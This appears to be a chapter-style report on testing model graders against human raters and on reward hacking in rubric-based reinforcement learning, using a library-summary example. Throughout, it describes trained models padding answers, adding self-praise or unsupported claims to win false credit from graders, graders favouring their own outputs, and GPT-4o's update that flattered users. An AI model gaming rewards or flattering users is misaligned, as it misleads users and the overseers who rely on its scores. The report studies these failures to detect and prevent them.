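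High agreement with people doesn't prove that a grader is accurate. A grader that copied the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues would agree with them perfectly and miss more than three quarters of the ordinary answers with factual errors.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a model may replace human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

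Suppose the library's first two raters pass a summary for accuracy, the third fails it and the model passes it. When the test leaves out the third rater, the model agrees with both remaining raters and the third rater agrees with neither, so the result favours the model. When it leaves out the first rater, the model and the first rater both agree with the second rater but not the third, and the tie counts in favour of both. For numerical scores, the test instead compares how far the model's score and the left-out rater's score are from the remaining raters' scores.

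After all the items, the model has a share of wins and ties against rater j, and so does the rater against the model. The model beats that rater if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^{\text{model}}_j > \rho^{\text{rater}}_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε is included because people cost more than a model. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests at once.

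The size of the allowance, ε, can change the result. Suppose that, out of 100 summaries, the model does at least as well as a rater on 85 and the rater does at least as well as the model on 88. With ε = 0.1, the model's rate must be significantly above 0.88 − 0.1 = 0.78. Its rate of 0.85 isn't, because a result this good would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.68 and the model beats the rater easily. A library that wants a stricter test can choose a smaller ε or require the model to beat more of the raters.

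Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On *SummEval*, the collection of expert ratings described in the previous section, no model passed overall without examples in its instructions. Most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for accuracy and fluency. With four scored examples in the instructions, two models passed on samples of 100 items. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases.

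*SummEval* may be an unusually hard test to pass. Its experts saw each other's scores when they rechecked large disagreements, which made it harder for a model to match two of the experts more closely than the third did. Today's models might also do better than those from 2024. But the uneven results across criteria are a good reason to run the test on each criterion separately.

The original test suits teams whose raters all judge the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for teams that divide the work. The adapted test repeatedly draws small panels of human ratings, replaces one rating in each panel with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets clearly worse. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

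Both tests use the raters as the standard, so a model can pass by repeating their mistakes. A team should run the planted-error test on its raters first, then on the model.

### Checks that still need people

Using a model to compare another model's work with a person's is risky, because models tend to favour their own answers. This may be why OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed less with people when grading work from OpenAI's more capable models.

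Hiding names may not remove this preference, because a model could favour its own way of writing without recognising it as its own. Using a grader from another company is a sensible precaution, but the library should still have people compare some of the summaries with a librarian's.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model's work is as good as a person's either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in another round of Epoch's test met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmarks.

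Tests of what readers learn from a summary should also use people. A model could answer the questions much more cheaply, but it might work out which loans "loans are extended to 21 April" refers to when a hurried borrower would not. A program can plant errors in summaries, but a person should confirm that each change makes the summary wrong.

The library can choose between human raters and a model grader separately for each criterion in the rubric. If the grader passes the comparison on coherence but misses planted errors, the library can use it to score coherence and keep human raters for accuracy. The library should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the grader, the rubric or the model that writes the summaries.

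## How the chosen measure changes what a model learns

A model grader that misses some invented details may be good enough to compare two finished models but too weak to train one, because training can make the model invent more of the details that the grader misses.

### Two routes from human judgement to a reward

Training produces far too many answers for people to score them all. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model go through 12,519 medical questions five times, answering each question 16 times per pass. That produced about a million answers, each with about 26 criteria to check. At one second per check, a person would need ten months without a break. Developers therefore collect human judgement in advance and have a model apply it.

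One way to use human ratings in training is to train a reward model on raters' comparisons, as OpenAI did in 2020. This helps with qualities such as tone because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, but people can't look up what the reward model has learned. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features, such as length, formatting and the raters' own biases.

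The other way is to write a rubric and have a model grader apply it. Developers can then read the criteria behind the reward and change them without collecting new votes. But a fault nobody thought to include in the rubric has no effect on the reward.

Both routes start from human judgement, but a rubric can contain little of it. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's models write the criteria for their medical and science questions from reference answers, some of which came from other models.

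### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric can list things that an answer should avoid as well as things it should include. Mahmoud and colleagues give wanted criteria a positive weight w and unwanted ones a negative weight. With c as 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k c_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - c_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for each wanted criterion it meets and each unwanted one it avoids. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, so it is always between 0 and 1. HealthBench, by contrast, gives no credit for avoiding unwanted criteria.

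Suppose the library trains a model to summarise its notices, using a rubric that gives one point for each of the eight facts in the closure notice. With a lenient grader, Summary A earns 7/8, or 0.875, and Summary B earns 5/8, or 0.625. The library then adds an unwanted criterion, "contains a claim that the notice doesn't support", with a weight of −4. A summary now gains four points if it makes no such claim, which raises the maximum to 12. Summary A makes one about the roof, so it stays at seven points and its reward falls to 7/12, or 0.58. Summary B gains the four points, and its reward rises to 9/12, or 0.75.

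In training, what matters is how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer,

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

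and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If A and B were the only two answers in the group, the first rubric would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The second rubric would reverse them. In a group of two, even a lead of 0.01 would give +1 and −1, so a small fault in the rubric can have as much effect as a large one.

Real groups in these experiments usually have 16 answers, and training repeats the comparison many thousands of times. The model would learn to pack in facts under the first rubric, and nothing would discourage it from adding a roof.

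### Better scores from rubric rewards

Rubrics can improve training. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The only difference between the training runs in this table is how the grader arrived at the reward:

| What the grader had when it gave an overall mark | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
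| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

In all five runs, the grader gave one mark from 1 to 10. Across the whole study, letting the grader read the rubric and choose an overall mark worked better than adding up points with the formula. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are hard to get right, though they make it easier to see where a reward came from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria for individual questions.

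The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In the main health results, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so some of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On multiple-choice science questions, where marking depends much less on a grader's opinion, training with rubric-based rewards raised scores by up to 7% relative to training with rewards given without a rubric, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

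### False credit from a weak grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal and two others from that team, set out to measure this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It happens when a model raises its reward without giving people what the reward was supposed to measure.

Researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B four times, using medical or science questions and either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel's judgements never affected training, so any gap between its scores and the reward had to come from the grader.

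Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its points. If the grader newly credited ten criteria worth equal points and all three panel members rejected the same four, the share would be 40%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
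|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini graded ordinary medical answers correctly about five times out of six. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong by the same standard. Training can raise the reward by teaching the model to write answers that the grader scores too generously. A grader's accuracy on a model's old answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform during training.

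The answers also stopped improving on an outside test. With the weak grader, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The weak grader gave false credit to larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, at a similar, rising rate, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

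Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 false credits by their cause. The three main kinds are easy to imagine at the library:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A grader might credit Summary A for "says that the library should reopen on 14 April, subject to inspection" because it has the date.
- In 34.6%, the grader filled in something the answer had left unsaid. It might credit "explains why the library is closing" to a summary that mentions repairs and a closure but doesn't connect them.
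- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right subject but lacked the required claim. A grader might credit "gives the cost of the repairs" to a summary that only calls them expensive.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. To test for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 500 questions. The same three leading models judged the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

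With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average scores from 1 to 7, when they judged without the rubric, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
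| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model's completeness score rose by 1.07 points, while accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Its answers became more like Summary A but much longer, growing from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The rubrics mainly rewarded the model for including things. When a language model classified all 12,956 criteria for these questions, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to avoiding something or being correct. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer needs, but they can't list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

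Accuracy scores may have fallen because the answers made more claims, rather than because the model became more careless. Over the course of training, answers to a given question that met more of the "include" criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (correlation −0.01). The judges' accuracy scale counts errors, so an answer with 40 claims and four errors scores lower than one with ten claims and one error. The two would score equally on a measure based on the share of supported claims.

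There are other reasons for caution. Even the judges without a rubric were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style. No people compared the two models' answers. On a separate set of medical and science answers that experts had marked, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

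The explanation based on the rubrics' weights is also unproven. Mahmoud and colleagues found that satisfied criteria, length and errors rose together, but they didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights to see whether the decline disappeared. They also ran each set-up only once. Still, the gap between 85.8% for one model and 78.4% for the other is hard to explain by chance, and all three judges scored the trained model lower overall.

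### Users' approval and the flattering GPT-4o

Rewards based directly on people's reactions can go wrong in a similar way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

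OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several rewards in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased flattery further because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with.

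The account doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change in them could matter. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering one scores 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.06 higher overall (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher.

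OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The new model did well on the standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests tracked flattery specifically, and OpenAI went ahead because users had liked the model. Like the new reward, the trials largely measured whether users approved, so they were unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem.

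OpenAI's account is an early explanation of the company's own mistake, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked useful by itself. The account gives good reason to think user ratings contributed, but not enough information to tell how much.

### Criteria against errors and padding

The most obvious remedy is to add the missing faults to the rubric, as the library did with unsupported claims. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the AdvancedIF team (He and colleagues) saw models fool the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers, and proposed criteria against this. For padding, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a useful seven-point scale on which an answer gets 7 only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. Repetition, pleasantries and caveats included just to sound thorough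 lower the score.

The only direct test in these studies found no benefit from training a model with criteria against common errors. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without them. They suspect that the language model writing the criteria couldn't predict which errors the trained model would make. HealthBench may also be a poor test of such criteria, because by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, about three quarters of the weight in its own criteria rewards answers for including something. People who have read the model's actual mistakes might write better criteria, but that would need to be tested separately.

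In the library's example, A loses four points under the criterion against unsupported claims for inventing the detail about the roof, and it would lose no more if it invented four others. Deducting points for each unsupported claim would fix this, but it requires a grader that can find and count them.

The other difficulty is that a heavy penalty rewards saying very little. "Riverside Library will close" has one fact and no unsupported claims, so it gets 5/12, or 0.42, and even a blank page gets 4/12. If the penalty were seven points instead of four, the one-fact summary would get 8/15 and beat A's 7/15. The library should work out what reward a useless but harmless answer would get under each penalty.

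### Single-part criteria and program checks

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36.0% of the false credits came from criteria that were only half met, so splitting such criteria should help. For example, "Reopens on 14 April, subject to inspection" would become one criterion about the date and another about the inspection, and A would earn credit only for the date.

Strict instructions don't stop graders from giving false credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion before it gets credit. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their graders the same rule, and the graders still broke it thousands of times. The researchers didn't test whether splitting the criteria into their parts would have worked better, but it would do little about the other 64% of false credits, in which the grader filled in a missing claim or accepted a vague one.

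Some criteria don't need a grader's opinion. A program can count words and bullets, and it can check a fact if a model first finds the fact in the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't shown the correct value, because it might copy that instead of what the answer says. In the library example, the model would copy the closure date and the program would check that it is 3 March.

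The study tested this on tasks with images, such as reading charts, using ordinary answers and answers designed to trick the grader:

| Kind of answer | Without program checks | With program checks |
|---|---|---|
| False credit when the final answer was missing | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| False credit for deliberate tricks | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Program checks prevented some of the false credit, but most of it remained. Even on criteria that a program checked, trick answers got false credit 21.4% of the time, because a model still had to copy out the value and the tricks could mislead it. False credit for tricks rose from 18.0% to 22.4% when the model could see the correct values, so those values are worth hiding.

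Across 15 tests, models trained with the full method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The method includes several other changes, such as failing answers that miss an essential criterion, so we can't attribute the whole gain to program checks. Program checks also suit only part of a summary. A program can confirm "14 April", but a grader still has to decide whether the summary makes the date sound certain.

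### Leaving out criteria at random

A model can exploit a loophole in a criterion more easily if the criterion counts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random selection of criteria each time they calculate the reward. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison is fair, and draw a new selection at the next step.

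They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, judge answers to questions from outside the training data. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. False credit here means the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected:

| Training | Claude's highest score | Claude's average score, steps 400 to 600 | False credit, steps 400 to 600 |
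|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half left out | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Leaving out criteria reduced the damage from long training but didn't prevent it. The science model still lost 16 points between its peak and step 600, while the model trained on the full rubric lost more than 21 from about the same peak. In medicine, stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have given 31.2%, better than the late average with criteria left out. Leaving out criteria therefore seems most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training.

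Nearly every result comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely by chance between runs. Yang and colleagues trained one smaller medical model twice with the same settings, and its average scores late in training were 23.1% and 26.2%. A two-point gain in medicine could therefore easily be luck. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and scores for most of the smaller models moved in the same direction.

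Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require the reopening date and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Leaving out too much does harm, though, and with about 60% left out, the medical model's late average was 27.7%, slightly below that of the full rubric.

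A more serious problem for the library is that its criterion against unsupported claims would also be missing from about half the steps, and in those steps Summary A would usually beat Summary B again. Yang and colleagues mention that a team could exempt criteria that must always count from removal, but they haven't tested this.

### Changing the rubric during training

A model under training develops habits that nobody could have foreseen when writing the rubric. Suppose the library's model starts ending its summaries with "This summary is complete and accurate" because the grader gives higher scores to summaries with that claim. The library could add a criterion against this, then check for new habits.

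Some members of Mahmoud's team had earlier proposed finding new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues leave updated rubrics, different weights and more criteria against errors to future work, so their study can't show how much false credit an update would remove. A person or model also has to identify each new habit, and the criterion against it may have a loophole too. The library should keep a fixed copy of the original rubric for tracking progress, because rewards from two versions aren't comparable.

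Yang and colleagues tested a method called POW3R that changes only the weights. It gives more weight to criteria that some answers in a group meet and others don't, because those best separate good answers from bad. In medicine, the late average was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights, and false credit was 42.2%, compared with 40.4%. One possible reason is that only some answers use a loophole the model has just discovered, so POW3R gives more weight to the criteria that the loophole satisfies. But this was a single run of a simplified version, and the difference is smaller than the gap between Yang and colleagues' two identical runs.

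*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's faults in place, and proposes repairing it before training starts. A team can do both. The library, for example, could write deliberately bad summaries that would still score well, fix the criteria that let them through, and keep watching the model for new habits afterwards.

### Noticing when training goes wrong

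If a team can't close every loophole, it can try to stop training when the model starts using one. The reward is no help, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric C in the model's instructions, have it write an answer y to a prompt x, and calculate

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

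Here π is the probability the model assigns to the answer, with or without the rubric, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four training runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak grader, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. But the panel used the same rubric as the grader, and a model could score well on Δ while its answers grew longer and less accurate. Δ can therefore help detect a bad grader but not an incomplete rubric.

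Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect exploits directly. It's normally hard to tell when an exploit began, so they built known ones into the reward. A grader scored each answer in the usual way, then added a bonus if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a special format. They trained a small model on eight combinations of task and bonus, and in six it learned to collect the bonus. This began as early as training step 68 for blessings in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task.

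Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then gave a language-model agent the training records without mentioning the bonuses. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the model was exploiting and searched for the step where it started. It found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately each missed three of the six exploits. Comparing answers across steps helps because self-praise that may seem normal in one answer stands out when a thousand answers all start including it after step 450.

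The test was easier than real training in one respect, because each run had only one planted bonus, while a real grader has many overlapping weaknesses. The six runs also can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Once the agent finds an exploit, a person still has to decide what to change.

### Human ratings kept out of training

All these checks rely on models, which may share the grader's blind spots. People can notice faults that no criterion mentions, as OpenAI's expert testers did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's raters also revealed the over-optimisation in 2020 by comparing summaries from models trained to different degrees. They could do so because their comparisons weren't part of the reward.

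The library could hold back some notices from training and have people judge the model's summaries of them at regular intervals. Raters should score the summaries on the rubric's criteria and also give an overall preference without using the rubric. If the reward keeps rising while the raters' preference for the new summaries falls, the library should stop training and read the summaries to find out why.

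Small samples will miss gradual changes. Suppose 90% of summaries are accurate at one check and 80% at the next. With 100 summaries in each check, the margin of error on that drop is also about ten points, so the library could barely distinguish it from chance. It could check more summaries, or have raters compare old and new summaries of the same notices so that differences between notices don't affect the result.

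The ratings become less independent each time the library uses them to make a decision, such as which version to release. The library should therefore use one set of ratings to decide when to stop, and collect another set, from different notices and preferably different raters, to report how good the final model is.

None of these studies compares training with and without such ratings, so there is no good estimate of how much harm the ratings prevent. The closest evidence is OpenAI's account, in which some people noticed something wrong but the company gave more weight to the numbers. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users look good. Human raters can also be wrong, especially if training has made the model's mistakes more convincing, so the library should keep testing its raters with planted errors.
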